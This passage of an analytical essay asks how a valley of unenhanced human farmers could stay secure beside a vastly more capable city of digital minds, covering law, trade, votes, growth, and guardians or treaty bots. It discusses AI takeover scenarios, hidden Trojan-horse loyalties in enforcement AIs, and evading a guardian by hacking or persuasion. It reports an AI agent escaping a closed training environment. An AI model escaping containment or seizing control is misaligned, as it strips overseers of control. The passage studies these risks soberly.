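The farmers are also too few to protect themselves by voting. Acemoglu and Robinson's poor could rely on the vote because they were the majority, whereas 40,000 farmers would cast 0.4 per cent of the votes in a joint election with ten million digital minds. Goldstein and Salib worry that AIs would outvote humans, and suggest capping the AIs' share of the vote, protecting minorities as the US Senate does, or putting some rights beyond the reach of ordinary legislation. These rules would help the farmers as long as the city's minds disagreed about the valley.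 If nearly all the minds wanted the valley, they could change the rules or ignore them, as Congress did with the Kiowa treaty.

Still, the vote has outlasted the threat of revolution in many countries, and the risk of riots doesn't seem to be the only reason voters there have kept it. People have built their lives around the rules and expect each other to defend them. The farmers would be much safer if the city's minds came to depend on a rule that happened to protect the valley too.

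### Property law among the powerful

Robin Hanson thinks property law could be such a rule. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares humans among far more capable robots to a person choosing a country to retire to. The retiree has few skills to sell, so she wants low prices and protection from thieves, and needn't care much whether the locals share her values. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves, Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably for a long time, however strange the robots' world is. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that if property is secure, even modest savings could support many descendants.

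Hanson did not explain why robots would keep applying the law to people who could no longer enforce it. Katja Grace offers an answer in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* She had assumed that law would protect humans only while AI was about as weak as they were, but she partly changed her mind. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Someone who wants to rob a city's farmers therefore needs allies who together hold most of the power in the city. Anyone he approaches may report him, and the more allies he recruits, the more likely someone is to do so.

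Even a recruit who was sure to get away with robbing the farmers would have a reason to refuse. Once the city has robbed one minority, everyone expects the next robbery to be easier to organise, and the recruit could belong to the minority robbed next. This reason doesn't depend on the farmers' strength, so it could hold however weak they become.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi uses Alaska as an example. The state is worth roughly a trillion dollars, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust American property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He argues that robbing humans would make AIs' own property less secure in the same way, even if the humans did no work and lived off what they owned.

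But Alaskans also have two senators, and relatives and friends in the other states. Grace sees the same difficulty with such examples. Nobody conspires to rob the elderly either, but the reason may be kindness rather than law. She suggests looking instead at people the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks they usually fare better than they would without law, but says she has not looked into it extensively.

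Assadi also points out that the plotters would have a commitment problem among themselves, like the one between the city and the farmers. Minds that agreed to seize the valley and divide it would have to trust one another not to cheat over the division or turn on the weakest partner next.

### Law that protects only the strong

Grace's argument fails if one agent is stronger than all the others together, because that agent needs no allies. The If Anyone Builds It website's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes several ways this could happen. One AI might pull ahead after a breakthrough and take control. A group of AIs might build a single successor to pursue all their goals, or merge their minds to avoid competing.

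The powerful might also keep a law but limit its protection to themselves. The United States protected white citizens' property for more than seventy years while it allowed them to own slaves. Slaveholders did not fear being enslaved next, because the law drew a clear line by race. Assadi considers whether the city could draw a similar line by reserving property rights for a single superintelligence, for minds that are extremely good at coordinating, or for AIs in general. He expects the last two lines to be hard to establish if many kinds of AI enter the economy gradually and work in mixed organisations with humans. Large differences in coordination already exist without the better organised side seizing property, as with Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach.

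Assadi argues that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. His clearest case of total expropriation is Tasmania, where British colonists suddenly met a people who had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities to negotiate with. He expects AIs to be more likely to rob humans if a powerful, sharply separate AI society appears all at once.

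This is a problem for the valley, which has a border, its own laws and a population defined by its refusal of enhancement. A plotter could plausibly say that the city would take only the valley and then stop. Grace warned that putting different groups under different laws from the start would be terrible for this reason. She thought humans would be safer among a vast range of robots and robot-human mixtures, with trade and friendships between all the groups.

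The farmers therefore have to choose between keeping the city at a distance and blurring the line between the two groups. If some posthumans own orchards in the valley and some farmers own shares in the city's companies, it is difficult to write a law that robs only the farmers, but the valley is no longer quite the place they wanted to protect. The exit right blurs the line while changing the valley less. The daughter who became posthuman still has parents in the valley, and if there are thousands like her, the city's posthumans might find it harder to think of the farmers as another people.

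Very capable minds may also not need law at all. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture at the University of Oxford, observed that rules help people because people forget things, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans but not perfectly, since they will still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour.

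Nobody knows how well digital minds will be able to verify each other's intentions. But any technology that lets posthumans prove their good faith to unenhanced humans could also help posthuman conspirators trust each other. Bostrom and Shulman expect better coordination tools to help criminal conspiracies as well as treaties. Unenhanced humans would gain from such tools only if posthumans committed to the agreement before they found a reason to conspire against it.

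### What the farmers can sell

Trade gives the city a more direct reason to leave the farmers alone. In a law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals, and their online summary, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, concludes that both would gain far more from trade than from war.

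The theory of comparative advantage shows why the farmers might still have something to sell to minds that do everything better. Suppose a machine in the city can check a kilometre of pipeline in an hour, a job that takes a farmer ten hours, but the machine could earn 500 by spending that hour on research. The city then saves money by paying the farmer anything less than 500 to check the pipeline. If better machines raise the value of an hour's research to 5,000, the farmer can charge more. Goldstein and Salib point out that human wages can therefore rise as AI becomes more capable, as long as plenty of valuable work remains for the AI to do.

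But the farmer also takes up space. If he does 200 such jobs a year, he saves the city at most 100,000. If each of his 20 hectares would earn the city 50,000 a year, his farm is worth a million a year to it. The city does better by trading with him than by ignoring him, but it would do better still by taking the farm and leaving the pipeline to a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in his essay on sunlight. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that both traders go on existing. Comparative advantage did not keep horses from being slaughtered for glue once people had cars, and the theory did not show that Europeans would gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

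Goldstein and Salib accept a version of this condition. If AI runs short of something people also need to live, most obviously land or energy, human wages stop rising with AI's abilities and start to fall. Trade would protect the farmers best if the city had moved its computers into orbit and had no use for wet hillsides.

Even then, a wider power gap could end the trade. Goldstein and Salib note that if the difference in intelligence becomes too great, explaining a job to a human may take more effort than the job is worth. To a digital mind running at a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute conversation with a farmer would seem to last about a week. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AIs might then pay to enhance humans so that they can work together, but the farmers have already refused enhancement.

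### Concern and reputation

The city might rob the valley even if it had very little to gain. If superintelligences surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would deprive them of very little sunlight, but a mind with no interest in anyone on Earth would still be slightly better off without the gap. Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 responds to a version of the common argument that the city would not bother to rob the valley because the universe is so large and the valley so small.

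Yudkowsky argues that humans can't count on superintelligences being too easygoing to want all the sunlight, as some people hope. If an AI went off to live quietly with one solar panel, the company that built it would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy superintelligence might find it easiest to create hard-working servants. And if most superintelligences were easygoing, it would still take only one ambitious one to want whatever sunlight was left.

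Yudkowsky is right that posthumans would have no reason to spare unenhanced humans merely because doing so takes few resources. But the small amount matters a great deal once posthumans have even a weak reason to spare them. A mind willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humanity would leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, and the share needed shrinks as posthumans gain resources. Posthumans would need to care only a little, but they would have to care about humans' choices as well as their welfare, since posthumans who cared only about welfare might upload everyone. Posthumans who grew up among unenhanced humans seem more likely to care in this way than minds that engineers built for profit, though nobody knows whether such feelings would survive a thousandfold expansion of the mind.

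Reputation could restrain a city that felt nothing for the farmers. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep the peace because each can punish the other for cheating, but Fearon shows that this breaks down if one betrayal can eliminate the victim. He compares the parties to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can retaliate once dead. Likewise, once the city can eliminate the farmers in one move, its reputation with them no longer restrains it.

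The city's reputation could still matter. Assadi argues that when Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokee, other tribes stopped taking American offers seriously, which made later wars more costly. The risk of losing credibility restrained the United States only while it needed to bargain with other nations, and it evidently did not restrain Jackson.

The city's minds might keep the agreement with the farmers if they expect to be overtaken themselves and want their successors to have a precedent for sparing the weak. Bostrom and Shulman apply similar reasoning to early AIs. They suggest that people have a selfish as well as a moral reason to treat these AIs decently, because later and more powerful minds may judge people by how they did so. A mind that expected to remain the most powerful forever would not have this selfish reason.

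### Growing first, coercing later

Restraints that come from rivals last only as long as the rivals do. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a group may avoid an attack that would bring it heavy losses now and race to grow instead, especially by using the resources of space. Once overwhelmingly stronger than its rivals, it can coerce them with little loss to itself. They also note that killing a country's people destroys what they would have produced, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces digital minds can keep their computers running for its own benefit. Conquest within the city might therefore bring the attacker more gain than wars between human states do, and one faction could end up with everything.

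Peace also saves both sides less when the stronger side can win without destroying much. In the earlier example, a war would destroy 20 of the 100. A city with a 99 per cent chance of winning could expect 99 per cent of the remaining 80 from fighting, or 79.2, so it could credibly promise to leave the farmers up to 20.8. If the city learned to win while destroying only 1, it could expect 99 per cent of 99, or about 98, and would willingly leave the farmers no more than 2.

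The same thing could happen to the bargain in which humans keep one ten-thousandth of everything. While neither side knows who will prevail, each has a selfish reason to accept it. Once that becomes clear, the stronger side loses this reason. It would then keep the bargain only because it had promised to, because its neighbours might react badly if it didn't, or because it thought breaking the bargain was wrong.

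| Reason to keep the agreement | Effect of a growing gap between city and valley | What else could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolt or sabotage | Fades, and ends when the farmers can do no serious damage | Backup copies, better policing |
| Gains from trade | Fade, and end when dealing with a farmer costs more than his work saves | A shortage of land or energy |
| The farmers' own trust | Becomes worthless when they can't retaliate | |
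| Reputation among other powers | Need not fade | One faction becomes dominant, or onlookers treat the farmers as a special case |
| Property law that the city's minds need themselves | Need not fade | One faction becomes dominant, the city's minds merge, or the law leaves the farmers out |
| Moral concern | Need not fade, and costs the city a smaller share of its wealth | The city's values change |

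Any lasting reason for the city to keep the agreement depends on what the city is like, and the farmers can influence that only while the city still needs their consent. If they use their bargaining power to get a larger payment, the city can take the money back later. They would do better to ask for limits on how much of the city's computing any one faction may own, and for property laws that cover farmers and digital minds in the same words.

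## How could growth, numbers and speed weaken protection without a breach?

Even if the farmers get both the limits on factions and the shared property law, and the city never breaks either, the valley could still become less secure every year. An agreement made between rough equals works differently once one side is ten thousand times richer or can create a million new voters in an afternoon.

### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

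Let the valley and the city start with equal wealth. The valley's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the city's by 30 per cent. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Years | Valley's wealth | City's wealth | Valley's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 14 | 8.9% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 190 | 0.9% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 2,620 | 0.09% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 36,119 | 0.009% |

After 40 years the farmers are about three times richer but own only about 0.01 per cent of everything, although nobody has taken anything from them. This is roughly the share that Shulman and Bostrom's bargain would reserve for humans. The farmers' share would keep falling about tenfold every decade, so from then on the city could guarantee them that share only by giving them more wealth each year.

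For many purposes, a person's share of total wealth doesn't matter. A farmer who is three times richer can eat better and build a warmer house. But if land prices rose in line with total wealth, the farmer's tripled wealth would buy about 1/5,500 as much land as before.

Farmers who already own their land may still struggle to keep it. If a hectare earns a farmer 3,000 a year but would earn the city 50,000, and buyers pay twenty times the yearly earnings, it is worth a million. An ordinary property tax of 1 per cent then comes to 10,000 a year, more than three times what the farmer makes from the land. American states avoid this problem by taxing much of their farmland on its value for farming, and the agreement would need a similar rule.

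*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two stages of decline. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't get necessities, because AI systems have bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, or because firms have stopped making things for so few customers. For example, the farmers might be the last people anywhere who buy tractor tyres. A city that can make almost anything could presumably still make tyres, so the greater danger is in goods that take a lot of land or energy.

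Defence depends almost entirely on each side's share of total wealth. Suppose each side pays 1 per cent of its wealth towards the guards on the border. At first each pays half the bill, but after 40 years the city pays 11,000 times as much as the valley. The guards' orders may not have changed, but the city now chooses their equipment, their training and probably their commanders.

Growth of 30 per cent a year can't last long. Starting from humanity's present level, energy use would reach the Sun's whole output in about 117 years. But that limit would come too late to preserve the farmers' share, which would by then be about a trillionth.

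They could slow the decline by owning part of what is growing. If they had put a tenth of their wealth into the city's companies at the start and reinvested all the returns, their share would have levelled off at about 9 per cent. But it is hard to invest in an economy whose most important firms don't exist yet. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power through rapid technological change. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

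The farmers should also be careful about accepting fixed sums. Treaties that Canada made with First Nations in the 1870s promised each member five dollars a year, and the government still pays that amount. Two treaties from 1850 were better drafted, because they promised larger payments if the ceded land earned enough. But the payment stayed at four dollars from 1875 onwards, and the Supreme Court of Canada did not rule that the Crown had broken its promise until 2024. The signatories' descendants had a case because the text tied the payment to the land's revenue. A farmer promised 10,000 a year without such a clause would have no grounds to sue.

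### Votes that anyone can copy

At 3.2 per cent a year, the Amish population doubles in about 22 years. A population of a thousand digital minds that doubled every month would outnumber the 40,000 farmers within six months. If each digital mind needs only 10 a year to survive, as in the earlier example, about 400,000 a year would support enough of them to outvote the whole valley.

The same copying can exhaust the budget for public incomes, even if the government pays humans more because they need more. Bostrom and Shulman note that any universal safety net has to limit reproduction in the very long run, since a population can always outgrow the budget. Digital minds can be copied so quickly that a safety net covering them would need this limit almost immediately.

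Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could copy themselves, constitutions would change so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most clones. For instance, a person who made copies might have to share a single vote with them, so a person with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

Making copies share their original's vote removes the reason to copy oneself before an election, but it does nothing about minds that engineers build from scratch, which have no original to share with. It also becomes less fair with time. A copy who has spent thirty years in another city, with her own work and friends, still has a thousandth of a vote, whereas human children get a whole vote however closely they resemble their parents. A rule against further copying would preserve the city's existing majority of 250 minds to every farmer, which already alarms the farmers.

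Goldstein and Salib worry instead that if AIs vote and their makers can choose their opinions, whoever buys the most computing power will win the election, and democracy will no longer be able to make believable promises to anyone. They would deny the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular human wants, because such an AI would in effect give its owner a second vote. They suggest capping the combined vote of AIs with goals of their own and limiting how fast those AIs may reproduce. They also suggest requiring political views to vary at random within every batch of new minds, so that nobody could manufacture a voting bloc.

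A cap on digital minds' combined share of the vote works however many of them there are. If farmers and digital minds each hold half the votes, a farmer's vote counts as much as those of 250 minds today. Once there are 400 million minds, it counts as much as those of 10,000. The minds then have a much stronger complaint against the law, even though it hasn't changed, and there are more of them to make it. The cap also requires a decision about which half of the electorate posthumans belong to. If a farmer's daughter keeps her human vote after she becomes a digital mind, so can everyone else who does the same, and the human half may gradually fill with digital minds that have never farmed.

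A quota on reproduction protects both voting power and the public income. If the law only requires a bond for each new mind's upkeep, the public income is safe, but a rich faction can still create as many voters as it can afford. Enforcing a quota requires inspectors who can look inside private computers, and a city with a quota will grow more slowly than one without.

| Rule | Protects votes? | Protects public incomes? | How it weakens over time |
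|---|---|---|---|
| Copies share one vote | Against copying, but not against new designs | No | Copies become separate people |
| Cap on digital minds' total vote | Yes | Only if humans use their votes for this | Each digital vote counts for less |
| Bond for each new mind | No | Yes | Rich factions can afford more bonds |
| Quota on new minds | Yes | Yes | Places without a quota outgrow those with one |
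| Entrenched rights | Limits what a majority can decide | Only if the rights include an income | Courts reinterpret them, or voters amend them |

Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would have to be in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. They expect all sides to agree to this early on, because a contest to manufacture voters would be expensive, uncertain and liable to ruin democracy for everybody. Such an agreement is plausible while nobody knows who would win. But entrenchment usually means requiring a larger majority, which a large enough group can reach alone. If an amendment needs three-quarters of all votes, the city can pass it without a single farmer. The farmers need a rule that only they can waive. Under the US Constitution, for example, no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees.

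Courts would also have trouble counting digital voters, because minds that can split, merge and run in several places at once have no obvious units. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib address this problem for lawsuits, where a court has to know which AI agent did the damage. Counting them for elections is harder, because the agents have a motive to look more numerous than they are.

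Shulman and Bostrom also propose a way to make the farmers' valley safer as the digital population grows. Engineers could create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and who will design the next generation to want the same. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering consent this way is wrong. They answer tentatively that whoever builds a mind has to give it some preferences, and that a mild concern for the original humans need not cause it inner conflict.

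Yet this is close to what Nozick's rule against made-to-order wants forbids. If the farmers accept it, they can hardly object when the city builds minds that long to work for nothing. The majority could also shrink. If each generation passed on the concern to 99 per cent of the next, little more than a third would still have it after a hundred generations. Digital minds might go through that many in a matter of years.

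### Eight hundred upheavals in one life

Human institutions rarely last for many lifetimes. Someone who lived in eastern Berlin from 1900 to 1990 would have lived under an emperor, a republic, the Nazis and a communist state. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if digital societies have wars, revolutions and expropriations as often as human societies have, but on their own faster timescale, a person would have to live through an implausibly large number of them in one lifetime.

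Suppose, again for illustration, that a society has one such upheaval for every 100 years its members experience. At a thousand times human speed, the city's minds experience 100 years in about five weeks, so a farmer who lives for 80 years sees 800 upheavals. If each upheaval has probability *r* of destroying the valley, the valley's chance of surviving all 800 is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰⁰. For that chance to be 90 per cent, *r* can be no more than about one in 7,600.

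| City's speed compared with humans | Upheavals in 80 years | Highest risk per upheaval for a 90% chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 10 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.013% |

A risk of 1 per cent per upheaval would leave the valley about one chance in 3,000 of outlasting the farmer. The government that signed the agreement might keep it until that government fell, and its successor might say that it had never promised anything. The Bolsheviks took this view of the Tsar's foreign debts in 1918.

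Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires extremely stable peace and economic protections. The arithmetic supports this conclusion if upheavals become more frequent in proportion to the speed of thought, which is doubtful. Some causes of revolution, such as bad harvests and worn-out power stations, don't occur more often when minds run faster. Faster minds can also negotiate faster, and an immortal mind has more to lose in a civil war than a twenty-year-old soldier.

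The calculation also assumes that the risk from each upheaval is independent of the others. Suppose instead there is a 50 per cent chance that the valley's protection is designed well enough to withstand any upheaval, and a 50 per cent chance that each upheaval carries a 2 per cent risk. The average risk is still 1 per cent, but the valley's chance of surviving all 800 upheavals is now about 50 per cent instead of one in 3,000. In that case the first few years matter most, because a valley that has survived a hundred upheavals probably has a sound design.

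Speed also weakens protection in peacetime. If the city amends its property law once in every year that its minds experience, the valley's lawyer has to read nearly three amendments a day. A 90-day notice period barely gives the farmers time to call a meeting and hire an expert, while the city's minds have about 250 years to prepare their case. The agreement could require any change affecting the valley to wait for a vote of the farmers, held at their own pace. That would burden the city, whose minds might experience a thousand years while the farmers decided, so it would be reasonable only for a short list of laws.

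### Beings that only expand

So far the city has been a single group with one growth rate. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom considered what happens when members of such a group compete. He argued against the belief that evolution tends to produce better and more interesting forms of life. Humans spend much of their time on humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation and sport. These activities may have helped people survive and reproduce in the past, for instance by showing potential mates and allies that a person had energy to spare. Minds that can inspect one another directly wouldn't need such displays. A mind that dropped them and used everything it had to make more of itself would multiply faster than one that kept them.

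A small difference in growth rates is enough to produce this effect. Suppose half the city's minds reinvest everything and grow by 30 per cent a year, while the other half spend a little on festivals and grow by 27 per cent. About 120 years later, when the minds are using all of the Sun's output, those that held festivals own about 6 per cent of the city, although nobody has harmed them. Bostrom imagined a bleaker version, in which minds replace more and more of their own parts with efficient standard modules until nobody is conscious, although the economy is flourishing.

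This matters to the valley because the minds that enjoy having human neighbours may be the same ones that hold festivals. But selection against kindness is weak if being kind takes few resources. A faction that gave up one ten-thousandth of its growth to leave the valley alone would take about 30,000 years to fall to half the size of a ruthless rival. Competition is a much greater threat to tastes that use a lot of resources, and to any protection that takes a noticeable part of the city's income.

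A patient mind could also expand as fast as the ruthless ones for a century and postpone its festivals until afterwards. That would suit a mind that doesn't care when good things happen, but the farmers can't put off living until the competition is over.

Bostrom proposed that a common authority change which minds succeed. It could tax minds that do nothing but expand and subsidise those that lead lives worth having, or it could restrict how fast the first kind reproduce. He thought this would work only under a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a world government or a superintelligent machine. Anyone outside its reach could ignore the limits and outgrow everyone who obeyed them. The minds it was meant to protect would also have to create it early, while they still had the power to do so. And the authority would need to define a life worth having.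 This is dangerous for the farmers, because it might decide that a life that ends at ninety doesn't qualify.

### Governments that no longer need people

The rules on votes, taxes and reproduction all depend on a government that wants to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues ask why governments serve ordinary people. Elections are the obvious reason, but governments have also always needed people to pay taxes, fight wars, staff offices and obey most laws without being forced. A government that ruins its people loses its revenue, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems earn the money and police the streets, officials lose these reasons to care what people want, even if everybody still has a vote. This can happen without any AI seizing power, if companies and governments keep replacing people with AI that is cheaper and better.

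Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens' work, and tend to give those citizens little say. They also doubt that one institution can make up for another's failure. If wages disappear, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

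Goldstein and Salib think this underestimates democracy. Voters don't want to starve, so if most lose their jobs, most will vote for redistribution. With that money, they will still be the economy's main customers, so firms will keep making what humans want even if AI does all the work. In *How to Count AIs*, they and Arbel add that taxing AIs may do less economic harm than taxing people, because AIs may have no leisure to choose over work when a tax makes work less rewarding.

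Goldstein and Salib also dispute the comparison with rentier states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose account of these states Kulveit and colleagues cite, described countries that live on money from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. He wrote that even a large rent earned at home would not make a country a rentier state. A government that taxes AI companies would depend on the citizens who own them, and those owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike. If a single company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think voters would find it politically easy to seize it or regulate it heavily and share out the proceeds.

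They are right that Beblawi's theory doesn't fit as neatly as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But an owner's strike is weaker than a worker's, because a government can seize a data centre and use all of its capacity, but it can't get operations out of a surgeon by imprisoning her. A worker who loses her savings can also earn more if her work is worth something, while someone who lives entirely on shares or a pension can lose everything at once.

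Their point about the single company reassures human voters because voters far outnumber the owners. It should alarm the farmers, who would be the few owners among ten million digital minds. If each farmer held two million stars, the majority would find them just as convenient to tax.

The evidence from rentier states is also mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the output of AI models, accepts the comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a high-income country whose government has long shared oil money with its citizens while giving them very little power. In the terms of Kulveit and colleagues, Saudis have mostly suffered relative rather than absolute disempowerment. *Position* is more persuasive when it advises governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

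Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that reinforce one another and hardly any that counteract them. In earlier technological upheavals, people formed movements, fought over what the technology meant and sometimes reversed its course. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict well before AI has displaced everybody, perhaps set off by the expectation alone. This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but a group can also lose power through a long series of conflicts, as British kings did, one of whom was executed.

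But resistance works best while the people resisting are still needed, so Jedlička's argument applies more to the next few decades than to a valley whose people live beside posthumans for centuries. After power has fully changed hands, the old formalities can last for a very long time. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although the King has no say in how the government spends them. The city could likewise send every new law to the valley's council for approval, and the council could keep approving laws that nobody in the valley understood.

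The farmers have one protection that most humans in this story would lose, which is that they still depend on their own work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, highlights its argument that cultures used to have to keep people productive, because a community that stopped working didn't survive. Where AI does the work, nothing eliminates a fashion or an ideology that makes people helpless. In the valley, somebody still has to milk the cows, so the farmers would notice fairly quickly if the city's entertainment stopped them from getting up in the morning. They would lose this check if they lived off a share of the galaxies and farmed only as a hobby.

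Even if the valley's culture thrived, it might matter very little elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with better tools for making art and closer ties between tribes, but are marginal within the countries around them. Many farmers would be content with that, but being marginal becomes dangerous when people elsewhere are deciding whether to keep protecting the valley.

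Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, keeping humans in charge of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates that can argue for them as fast as other AIs. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan. Limits on AI influence reduce what AI can produce, and the larger the loss, the stronger the temptation to evade them. A country that keeps its limits may also fall behind one that drops them. If a single city promised to grow slowly, ration new minds and wait for the farmers' vote, its promise would therefore protect the valley only as long as no other city outgrew that one.

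## Could a guardian make the protection permanent?

To be safe from the next city as well as this one, the farmers need protection that binds every city. A guardian stronger than all the cities together could provide this. The parties could instead build an AI to enforce their agreement, or make sure that most new digital minds want the valley to survive. Each option relies on minds whose goals stay the same while the city's interests change, so the farmers would have to trust whoever designed those minds.

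### Outgrow the posthumans or hold them back

A guardian that is stronger than everyone today may not stay that way. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with ten times the city's strength and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the city grows by 30 per cent. The city catches up in about 29 years. A guardian that starts a thousand times stronger keeps its lead for about 86 years, roughly one farmer's lifetime. So the guardian has to grow as fast as the posthumans or limit how fast they grow.

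To stay as strong as everybody else combined, the guardian would need half of all the resources that matter in a war. That is five thousand times the one ten-thousandth that Shulman and Bostrom's bargain reserves for humans. Nobody could overrule the guardian if its design turned out to be faulty.

The guardian would need a smaller share of the total forces if defence were much easier than attack. If an attacker needed a hundred times the defender's forces, a guardian with 1 per cent of the total could hold off everyone else. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case their first owners could keep them indefinitely. That would make the farmers' claims to distant stars more secure, provided they had guards there, but it would do little to protect a valley downriver from the city. It would do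 more for the design that gives baseline humans the whole Earth, since that puts some distance between the two groups.

Holding the posthumans back takes fewer resources but restricts the freedom that the order was supposed to protect. The farmer's daughter could still leave and transform herself, but only up to a limit. A limit on weapons would restrict her less than a limit on minds. The guardian might let her think as fast as she liked but forbid any group to own more than a tenth as many forces as the guardian. But a very capable mind may not need its own forces if it can hack into other people's or persuade their commanders. At some point, the guardian would have to limit how clever posthumans become in order to limit what they can do to others.

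In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, two of the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman don't think that giving an AI good goals is enough, because even if it is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, the farmers should worry about a vastly superior guardian even if its designers made no mistakes.

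The proposal is still vague. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, reads it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since Altman and Brockman do suggest a measure (how well a model predicts text) and say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They also explain why the limits have to be shared. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A city that limited its own growth to protect the valley would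 be at the same disadvantage.

Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They were writing about AI, but if people can be enhanced, the effect of this rule depends heavily on who counts as "people". Suppose the limit is ten times the ability of the most capable person. If posthumans count, the limit rises every time one of them is enhanced, and the farmers fall further behind even if everybody obeys the rule. If only baseline humans count, their abilities never raise the limit, and the farmers' decision to stay as they are holds everyone else back permanently.

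### Why the guardian must also watch the valley

The farmers could be dangerous too. Goldstein and Salib think terrible weapons may come within reach of ordinary citizens, and if so, farmers would be able to get them as well. A farmer would not need to understand how a lethal germ works if he could buy a machine that made it. If, for illustration, each of the 40,000 farmers had a one in a million chance every year of releasing such a germ, there would be a 4 per cent chance each year that somebody did, and a 96 per cent chance that it happened within 80 years.

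Digital minds can't catch diseases, so most of the victims would be other baseline humans. The farmers therefore have the best reason to want a guardian that looks for such weapons. The city would also have reason to, because someone in the valley might build an AI that escaped and attacked the city's computers, or buy one from a posthuman who wanted to attack the city without being blamed.

The guardian could monitor the valley without watching every farmer. A community that refuses most advanced technology has few machines that could make a dangerous germ or run a dangerous AI, so the guardian could keep track of those machines and inspect goods at the border. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that automated inspectors of private computers could run on published code, so anyone could check how they work. The valley would still have to accept some surveillance it did not choose. It would also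 need a fixed list of what the inspectors may look for, because a guardian that could extend the list at will might eventually search for banned books or unvaccinated children.

### Who designs a treaty bot and who inspects it

The parties might prefer to build an AI whose only purpose is to enforce their agreement, which Bostrom and Shulman call a *treaty bot*. It could enforce promises that are too vague for an ordinary contract. For example, if the city promised not to spoil the valley, the bot would decide whether a new tower on the ridge spoils it. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence, and that they would be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them.

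Each side has to be sure that the other has not built a secret loyalty into the bot. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two parties who distrust each other could design it together and make it transparent to both. This works between equals but fails if one side can't detect a "Trojan horse", a hidden flaw or instruction that the other has slipped in. The city's engineers could hide one in a single line of code that the farmers might study for years without noticing anything wrong.

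They could instead let the less able side, the farmers, design the bot and let the posthumans inspect it. The farmers would know what they put in, and they would be very unlikely to sneak anything past the inspectors. But they may be unable to build a bot capable enough to recognise when the city was cheating. A city a thousand times faster could presumably invent methods of cheating that the farmers had never thought of.

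The farmers' best chance of designing a good bot would come early, before the power gap became too wide. But the bot would have to keep improving as the city did, and somebody would have to design each improvement. If the city designed them, the danger of a Trojan horse would return. If the bot redesigned itself, the farmers would have to hope that it copied its own loyalties correctly, since they could no longer check.

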